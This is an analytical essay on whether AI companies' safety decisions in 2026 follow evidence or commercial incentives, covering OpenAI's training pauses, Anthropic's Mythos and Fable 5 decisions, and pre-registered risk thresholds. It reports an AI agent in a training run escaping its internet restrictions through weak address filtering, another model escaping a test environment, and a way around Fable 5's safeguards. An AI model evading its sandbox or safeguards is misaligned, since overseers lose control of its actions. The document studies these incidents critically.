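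In both industries, the danger was real and the company preferred the remedy it would be selling. Disinterested experts were the best guide to whether the company was right, while timing and cost were better evidence of why it spoke when it did.

### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. It exploited weak filtering in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI said it stopped the run, and later paused the rest of its most advanced training, because an assumption in its safety case had failed, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI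 models* (2026). On October 23 OpenAI said it had resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

As far as outsiders could see, OpenAI lost about a month at most, along with the work already done on the affected run, which it decided to abandon and replace. ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running, so the pause didn't directly interrupt sales. It was the second halt of the summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the earlier one, in August, which followed another model's escape from its test environment.

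The safeguards may reduce OpenAI's training more than the pauses. OpenAI said in August that new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of its training and computing power were the bottleneck, OpenAI would get about 17% less training from the same machines (1 − 1/1.2), the same loss as halting training for two months every year. When OpenAI resumed frontier training, it also barred internet access during training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*), which presumably makes some skills harder to teach.

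OpenAI could expect to recover part of the cost of pausing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed with them, so carrying on would have looked terrible. Another escape might also have brought lawsuits or a compulsory halt, so even a company that cared only about money had good reason to find the fault before that happened.

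That limits the pause's diagnostic value. If 90% of companies that track the evidence and 60% of those that track incentives would stop training after such an escape, the value is 90/60, or 1.5. An observer who began with even odds should then put the chance that OpenAI tracks the evidence at 60%. The decision to stop the first run is somewhat better evidence than the public announcement, because OpenAI made that decision before the publicity. Discarding the run also suggests that the pause was more than a gesture, although a model that had learned to evade its restrictions might not have been worth much as a product.

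Nobody can cleanly separate the money OpenAI lost from the reputation it gained, since it was dealing with several scandals at once. Its decision not to go public in 2026 is even harder to interpret. Altman cited safety, but the newsletter *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists mounting losses, high computing costs and uncertain valuations as other reasons to wait. By Karpf's standard, OpenAI passed a test that Anthropic failed, but it may have waited only because it was a bad time to sell shares.

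Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own in August. It had found three escapes in a review of more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. According to Beijing Business Today, Anthropic responded by suspending inessential training, freezing some training environments and moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Taking engineers away from products is expensive and earns little praise, which makes it useful for outsiders to look for.

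### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic risked more in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors, and Anthropic sued.

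The contract was a small part of the cost. Even the full $200 million would have been little more than one day's revenue for Anthropic by the third quarter of 2026. The label was potentially much more expensive. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though a company suing over its losses has a reason to give a high estimate. The Pentagon had threatened the label before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew it was risking more than the contract.

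Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days, and the refusal probably appealed to recruits too. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. By his account, then, a reputation for restraint helps Anthropic compete for staff. That reputation may have been worth more to the company than the contract.

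Anthropic later sold far more than it had before the dispute and held a record stock market listing, but this doesn't show that the refusal helped its business. Demand for AI was growing quickly, and Anthropic might have sold even more without the dispute. Its motives have to be judged by what it expected in February. Goodwill was new and uncertain then, and the federal government was threatening the company, so refusing was a poor bet for a company that wanted only money. The refusal is therefore better evidence of principle than OpenAI's pause, which both safety and self-interest favored.

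However, this is evidence about only one kind of decision, in which Anthropic was willing to lose business over how a customer might use a model it was already selling. A company could do that and still be too optimistic about the risks of its next model, because customers and staff who admire a refusal to build weapons may never notice that the company has interpreted a test result too favorably. Assessing Anthropic's decisions about releasing its Mythos and Fable 5 models therefore requires separate evidence.

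## AI company safety judgments that also paid: three cases

In 2026 Anthropic withheld one model from the public, secretly limited the help that another gave to AI developers, and kept building more capable models. It gave safety reasons for all three decisions, and each decision may also have helped its business. The two motives are easier to tell apart from the evidence in some of these cases than in others.

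### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders fix software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

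Anthropic was more cautious than its safety framework required when it withheld the model. The framework's capability thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks, so the company could rate catastrophic risks as low and still withhold the model. But Anthropic had never said how good at hacking a model would have to be for the company to withhold it, so outsiders had no standard to check the decision against.

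Withholding the model may have helped Anthropic commercially, since the announcement also advertised the model's power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained of "purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and wondered whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment without scrutiny, according to *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*. Anthropic may also have lacked enough computing power to serve millions of customers. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told its investors this was the real cause. OpenAI is a competitor, so its claim is weak evidence, but the Financial Times also pointed to limited computing capacity. Amodei denied that explanation.

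A shortage of computing power matters because the company would then have lost little revenue by withholding the model. Suppose 80% of companies that follow the evidence would withhold such a model. Among companies that follow their incentives, suppose 10% would withhold it if they had the capacity to sell it widely, and 50% if they did not. The decision then has a diagnostic value of 8 for a company with spare capacity and only 1.6 for a company without it. An observer who began with even odds would end up 89% confident that a company with spare capacity followed the evidence, but only 62% confident if the company had none.

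But a shortage doesn't fully explain what Anthropic did. A company with too little to sell can raise its price or ration its customers, and in June Anthropic did charge twice as much for its next big model as for its previous best public one. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted the chosen partners to cybersecurity work, although a company that needed a respectable excuse might have added that rule. In February, when the public didn't yet know the model existed, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version before letting staff use it widely, because it feared damage to its own systems. That check can't have been for publicity, but it delayed staff use by only a day and concerned a different danger.

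Khlaaf was right that readers of the April announcement had to take much of it on trust. Some of the vagueness is innocent, because security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's owner has fixed it. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for cyber and other risks. Such tests can show whether the danger was real, but not why Anthropic acted on it. The software developer Simon Willison thought the security risks were credible and justified the delay. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. But OpenAI has the same commercial interest in making its models sound powerful, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's.

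In an April passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely, but first needed to make progress on safeguards that block dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards out on a less capable model. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this release describes safeguards that stop Fable 5 from answering high-risk requests, many of which go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners.

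In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company chose that time because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic had named this condition in April, so it did not invent the reason in June. However, almost any company could claim to have met a condition to "make progress". The testing is better evidence. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeats them.

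The judgment about biological weapons was closer. In April, a model met Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams to make them. By June, it had to be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the June threshold, but that it could probably speed up a well-resourced team and materially raise the team's chance of success, which sounds like the significant help described in the April threshold. In one exercise, on a plant disease, two of three teams of general biologists with access to the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists.

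Anthropic had said in April that it would probably change the threshold's wording because the old version, read literally, already covered many existing models. It also restricted advanced biology requests in Fable 5. Even so, its judgment is harder to trust when the model falls short only of a threshold the company recently rewrote.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that this level of ability was "widely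 available from other models", although two months earlier it had considered a model of this class too dangerous to sell.

The statements sound contradictory, but they describe different things.

| Date | What Anthropic was describing | How it described the cyber danger |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview, for partners only | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers |
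| June 9 | Mythos 5, for partners only | Modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks |
| June 9 | Fable 5 with its safeguards on | About as capable as Opus 4.8, which takes over the risky requests |
| June 12 | One narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards | Finds minor, known flaws that other public models also find |

Anthropic could believe all of this without contradiction, and its June statement did not withdraw the April warning. But the government's order also covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic argued almost entirely about Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was not safe to release to the public in April, the government had some reason to care which foreigners could use its more capable successor, and the statement did not address this.

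Anthropic's emphasis also changed with its interest. It stressed the danger when it was deciding who could use the model, but emphasized how ordinary the findings were when the government was deciding. People hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard, as Kunda's caffeine experiment showed. In Anthropic's defense, it says it warned at launch, before the order, that narrow ways around its safeguards would exist.

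The government was letting selected companies use Mythos again by June 26, according to a Semafor report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). When the order came, Reece thought Anthropic seemed annoyed and so doubted that the affair was marketing, but added that telling everyone a model is dangerous influences how they see it. If the April warning did help bring about the order, it was expensive publicity. That would be evidence that the warning wasn't a calculated stunt, but Anthropic could still have sincerely exaggerated the danger.

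Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic would have withheld Mythos Preview if it had had plenty of computing power. Anthropic's capacity forecasts from that spring would help settle this, as would dated records showing whether staff proposed withholding the model before or after they saw those forecasts.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also gave weaker help with building frontier AI systems without telling users, whereas it visibly handed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed the hidden restriction in its 319-page system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted at length before the company replaced it. The company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

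Press accounts differ on what the limit was for. Axios listed distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) among the requests that Fable 5 would not handle directly, but Anthropic treated distillation as a separate category. The company said it set the limit on AI development because it worried about speeding up AI progress in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two further reasons. The company's terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems, and it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

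A company with the best model has an obvious commercial reason to stop its rivals' engineers from using that model to catch up. Anthropic called the restrictions "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card, though it may only have meant that they enforce the ban on building competing systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had described the danger of speeding up less careful developers before the company limited Fable 5, so the safety reason was not invented for the occasion. The report listed several ways Anthropic might be doing this: other companies could copy its models or learn from leaks, its commercial success could draw more investment into AI, and its demand for computing power could lead suppliers to build more. It also said that faster progress might reduce some risks. The limit in Fable 5 dealt only with help to other developers, the part of the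 problem where acting would also hamper competitors.

Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed restricting the leader instead. The company with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it that way. The frontier would then stop advancing, but only if each rival that caught up kept the same promise. Anthropic had made no such promise. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into its production systems, and AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

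Anthropic could defend the difference by saying that its safeguards are better than other developers', which may be true. But the limit depended on what customers were building, not how careful they were, so it treated cautious and reckless laboratories alike.

In the same system card, Anthropic made a permissive judgment about the same ability. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automated research, because the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not doubled the company's pace of progress. METR, an outside evaluator, reached a consistent conclusion. Anthropic's two judgments don't conflict, because a model can fall well short of that threshold and still be useful to a rival. But Anthropic restricted outsiders on much weaker evidence of acceleration than it required before restricting itself.

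The secrecy is more revealing than the limit itself. Hiding a safeguard can make sense, because people who don't know about it won't try to get around it. But that reason applies at least as well to biological weapons, and there Anthropic told users when it was blocking them. It hid only the limit aimed at other AI developers. Secrecy in biology would arguably have misled honest scientists, but AI researchers faced the same problem. Someone comparing training methods might have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do and built on it.

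*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the policy appalling and anti-science. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he says Anthropic applies its safety policies unevenly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to develop an AI scientist, feared the policy would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Many of the critics also had an interest, because they wanted the model for their own work. But Goldman adds that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

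Anthropic backed down the day after the release. It said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and promised that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well. Willison welcomed this but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons for not letting others develop frontier models with Fable. He accepts that those reasons may be a mixture of competition and safety.

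Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction, so it lost little of whatever competitive advantage the restriction brought. The reversal does suggest that secrecy was never essential to safety. If Anthropic had thought it was, it would probably have said how it planned to replace the lost protection. In its apology, it warned only that the safeguards might block more innocent requests while it refined them. But Anthropic may have valued the secrecy and given it up because it couldn't withstand the outcry.

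Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would restrict this kind of help if the requests did not come from competitors. Exempting rivals whose safeguards were as good as its own would be informative, because Anthropic would be following its stated reason exactly and losing a commercial advantage.

OpenAI was more open about a similar mixture of motives in September 2024. When it announced o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, it said it would show users a summary of this reasoning and hide the original. Its stated reasons included the user's experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Admitting to a commercial reason is easy and doesn't reveal how much it influenced the decision. OpenAI could also have overrated the safety benefit because the decision suited it, but readers knew from the start to allow for that.

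### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's most far-reaching judgment is that a careful company makes AI safer by remaining among the leaders. This is a permissive judgment, and nearly everything the company sells depends on it. The argument, which Anthropic makes in its February risk report and its safety framework, rests on four premises:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
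2. A company at the frontier can reduce the danger in ways that others can't.
3. The company is more careful than its rivals and will remain so while it competes with them.
4. The good it does outweighs the harm it causes by speeding up the race.

Anthropic argues in its safety framework that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It used this argument to justify dropping an earlier commitment to pause, though it said the situation had not yet arisen.

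The field's history gives some reason to doubt that others would always have built the same thing. The journalist Karen Hao describes in her book on OpenAI how Amodei, who then worked there, argued for making language models bigger as fast as possible while delaying their release. One result was GPT-3, which got the industry interested in such models in 2020. Even then, Google's leaders did not fully commit to them until OpenAI released ChatGPT. If OpenAI had held back, the race might have started later. Hao's account also shows that Amodei made a similar argument before Anthropic existed, although he already had a career invested in it.

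One company's withdrawal would probably make less difference today, because at least nine companies work at or near the frontier. But a company that doesn't want to lead could stay in the market and, for example, sell models slightly less capable than the best ones available, which would add less to the pressure on everyone else. To justify leading, Anthropic has to show that selling such models would give up most of the benefits.

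Anthropic says working at the frontier lets it make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to adopt and for lawmakers to consider realistic, and gives it credibility when it tells governments what AI can do. It cites training and testing methods that others now use, and its support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Outsiders can contribute too. Anthropic estimates that, at any given time, the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misbehavior in its released models. Their work depends on someone building frontier models, but not necessarily Anthropic.

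Khlaaf disputes what Anthropic counts as safety. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that since its first policy the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, Anthropic could meet its own definition of safety and still leave many people no safer.

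The evidence that Anthropic is unusually careful is mixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the company's February claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. This criticism concerns the reasoning and doesn't show that the risk was high. A more concrete failure came out later. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

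Those figures come from an Anthropic risk report that also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. A company concerned only with its image would have preferred not to publish the figures or the new estimate. So the episode is evidence that Anthropic was careless but candid. The argument also requires comparing Anthropic with its rivals, and those that publish less may have had worse failures that nobody has heard about.

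The hardest question to settle is whether the good outweighs the harm. If Anthropic's safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10% and its contribution to the race raises that chance by 10%, the combined effect is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and the world is very slightly safer with Anthropic in it. If the race effect is 12%, the result is 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008, and the world is slightly more dangerous. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely. With evidence this ambiguous, wishes can easily influence the estimate, and Anthropic's staff have good reason to hope that the race effect is the lower figure.

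In the February report, Anthropic called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" and concluded that its continued development of AI was worth the risk. In June, it cited that report's discussion of acceleration to justify limiting the help that Fable 5 gave to other AI developers. Anthropic was uncertain about the danger both times, but it restricted other developers while continuing its own development and promising to keep assessing the danger.

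Anthropic has, however, asked for restrictions that would bind everyone. On June 4 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Five days later it released Fable 5, as *Anthropic ships Fable 5, the model it just warned us about* (2026) points out. The release is consistent with Anthropic's argument, which rejects only pausing alone. But until there is a general agreement, Anthropic can keep releasing models without contradicting itself.

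Some observations would still count against the argument:

- Rivals quickly match Anthropic's abilities but not its safeguards.
- Rivals' internal records show that they brought releases forward because of Anthropic's.
- Researchers without frontier models of their own produce most of the safety methods that companies come to rely on.
- Anthropic weakens its own protections in order to keep up.

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is already some evidence of the last kind, because the company explained it by pointing to what other developers might do. None of these would be decisive alone. For instance, if other developers were slow to copy Anthropic's safeguards, that could mean the strategy needs more time.

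Anthropic writes that it doesn't see its position at the frontier as something to preserve under all circumstances, but it does not say there when it would give that position up. It also expects its account of the benefits of competing to become "more load-bearing if and when risks rise". The company will therefore rely on that account most when its models are most dangerous and when it may have the most money at stake.

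## Risk thresholds fixed in advance

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without a published rule on cyberattacks, and it rewrote its rule on biological weapons between April and June. Researchers in medicine and psychology have a remedy for both problems, called pre-registration. Before they see any results, they publish a dated record of what they will measure and how they will judge it.

A company that pre-registers a safety test has to fix the measure, the cut-off and the consequence. Suppose it publishes a plan in March to have 20 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with the model's help. If five or more succeed, the company will call the model dangerous and keep it off the market until it has better filters. In June, seven succeed. Managers may argue that two of the seven had done similar work before, that eight would have been a fairer cut-off, or that a rival already sells something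 just as capable. They may be right, but anyone can compare their argument with the March plan and see what changed. If the company had published nothing in March, its staff could have settled on a cut-off of eight in June without noticing that the result had influenced them.

A company that fixes the measure in advance but not the cut-off can decide later what counts as a high score. Even if it fixes both, it can admit that a model is dangerous and still sell it unless it has also committed to what it will do when a model crosses the cut-off. Precise wording matters too. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* argues that the more specific and falsifiable a pre-registered claim is, the stronger the evidence if it succeeds.

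### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known figures on pre-registration come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements in heart medicine. The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where they must name their main outcome.

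Registration could have this effect because a trial usually measures many things. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure, and researchers look at ten independent measures, the chance that it seems to work on at least one is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who name their main outcome afterwards can pick that one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, Kaplan and Irvin found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the declared one, so without registration, researchers might have reported nearly half of these trials as successes.

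Other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute became more closely involved in running the trials it paid for. Kaplan and Irvin found other explanations less convincing. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. A shortage of promising new drugs doesn't explain it either, because regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials. But since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at the same time, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Very large trials often have disappointing results anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 favored the treatment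 on the main outcome.

The 12 trials with a benefit on another outcome are better evidence than the fall from 57% to 8%, because they don't depend on comparing two eras. They show how often researchers could have chosen a flattering outcome, though not how many earlier researchers did so.

### Registers that nobody reads

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare any change of outcome, but 58 of the trials had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported only 76% of their planned main outcomes and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

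A rule can be public and widely endorsed but still mostly unenforced. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter they received, and the latter said it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

Goldacre and colleagues didn't count a change as an error if it had been declared. They added two outcomes of their own at the end of the study and disclosed this. *Comparing dream to reality* reports that researchers deviated from the plan in 25 of 27 pre-registered psychology studies and disclosed every deviation in only one. Deviating can be the right decision, because a team that follows a bad plan still gets a bad answer. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes the same point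 against people who treat pre-registration as a guarantee of rigor. An AI company that changes a threshold may likewise have improved it, but readers can only judge that if they have the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change.

### Hiding which way the result points

Pre-registration requires people to foresee the choices they will face, which is hard with a new kind of model. Blind analysis lets them make some of those choices later, while they still can't see which conclusion each choice would favor. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of it in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun explained that a computer holds the true results and shows researchers a disguised version, with random noise, a systematic distortion or scrambled labels. They make their decisions about the analysis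 and then lift the blind. They can do more analysis afterwards, but must label it "post-blind" so readers know to trust it less.

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how experimenters whose result disagrees with the accepted value look for mistakes until it agrees, and then stop looking. Some physicists adopted blind analysis after recognizing this habit. People in Ditto and Lopez's saliva experiment behaved similarly, taking longer to accept bad news. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how a physicist named Dunnington avoided the problem in an early measurement of the electron by not measuring one crucial angle accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. After noticing how many corrections a group that had claimed to find free quarks was making to its data, the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the group use blind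 analysis. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) reports that the group published no further results on the subject.

A safety team could work blind when it has to decide whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a tool broke. Someone could mix the new model's transcripts with those of two older models and remove the names before the team decides which runs to discard. This would keep the team from rerunning only the results it disliked, though a distinctive writing style might still give the new model away.

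*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) warns that blinding can hinder the search for errors and hide unexpected events. An AI company couldn't leave everyone unaware that a model had just broken out of its test environment. MacCoun addresses a similar worry about patients in medical trials by having a separate monitoring team that sees everything while the analysts stay blinded.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

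Capability thresholds are the AI industry's closest equivalent to pre-registration. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and built it on what it calls if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic defined the nearest levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, because it didn't yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need.

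Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI points out that the policy always had an escape clause, though many readers took the commitment to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second extended this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

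The policy did change what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025, the company could no longer make a good case that its models would be little help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, so it activated stricter protections, called ASL-3. It had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and it still had none nine months later. Anthropic took on a real burden on ambiguous evidence, which is the opposite of what we would expect from motivated reasoning, though it also considered that burden reasonable.

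The higher levels would have been much more expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards, such as security against thieves backed by a major state, are now only recommendations, and the implied pause is gone. Anthropic explained that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It also relied on its argument for staying at the frontier. Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

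### The price of admitting a result

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, published a personal account of it the same day. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the old policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone, with little benefit to the public. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

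Karnofsky's description of the pressure is valuable because companies seldom admit to such pressure. But it also supported a change he had been advocating for a year, so it isn't purely a statement against interest. His assurance that the pressure did no harm is weaker evidence. Moore and colleagues' agents also knew they were somewhat biased, yet they greatly underestimated the effect on their valuations. Karnofsky may be right, but outsiders would need the test results and the early drafts of the risk judgments to check.

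Critics on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, were less forgiving. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that the change meaningfully broke a promise. Habryka accepted that the text had always allowed revisions, but said employees had often dismissed people who predicted a revision. Another commenter argued that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to drop useful protections, it should say so loudly and campaign for a general pause.

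GovAI's first reaction was also rather negative, but its researchers came to accept the change. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They argue that if the company had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a perverse incentive to claim that its models added little to the existing danger. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about what it would do, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Habryka and GovAI could both be right, since a company may be wise to withdraw a commitment and still be at fault for having let people rely on it.

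The disagreement comes from a problem with any threshold that a company applies to itself. Suppose a model has crossed one. A company that follows the evidence might admit this 80% of the time and miss it the other 20% because its tests are imperfect. If an admission means halting sales, a company that follows its incentives might admit it only 10% of the time. The first company is then eight times as likely as the second to admit a crossing, so an admission is evidence of sound judgment, but outsiders will rarely hear one from the companies they most need to worry about. If an admission has no commercial consequences, both kinds of company will make it 80% of the time, and it won't help outsiders tell them apart.

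A threshold that costs a company nothing to cross therefore can't test the company's motives. Outsiders may still learn more about the model from it, because even a biased company has no reason to hide the result. Karnofsky makes this argument for the new risk reports, in which a company can admit to a high risk without automatically having to stop. The drawback is that the threshold no longer restrains the company.

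Events in November 2026 fit his argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automating AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded that its new Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner says that both statements can be true.

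Anthropic may have found this easier to declare because it no longer implied a pause, but there are other explanations. A company that is about to sell shares can face lawsuits if it understates a risk, and investors may be pleased to hear that AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic had also already done some of the work that version 3.0 required for this threshold, including developing an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that worked better than its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on October 6.

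On November 30, nine months after it dropped the implied pause, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicico, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. Outsiders can judge how it ends only if they know the conditions for ending it in advance.

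### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

In early February 2026, before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had set numerical cut-offs for its automated tests, and the model passed most of them. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and the cut-off was a 100-fold improvement. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental setup. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours.

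A low score on these tests would have shown that the model was well short of the threshold, but a high score didn't show that it had crossed it. Anthropic decided that the tests were no longer useful and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better supporting tools, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

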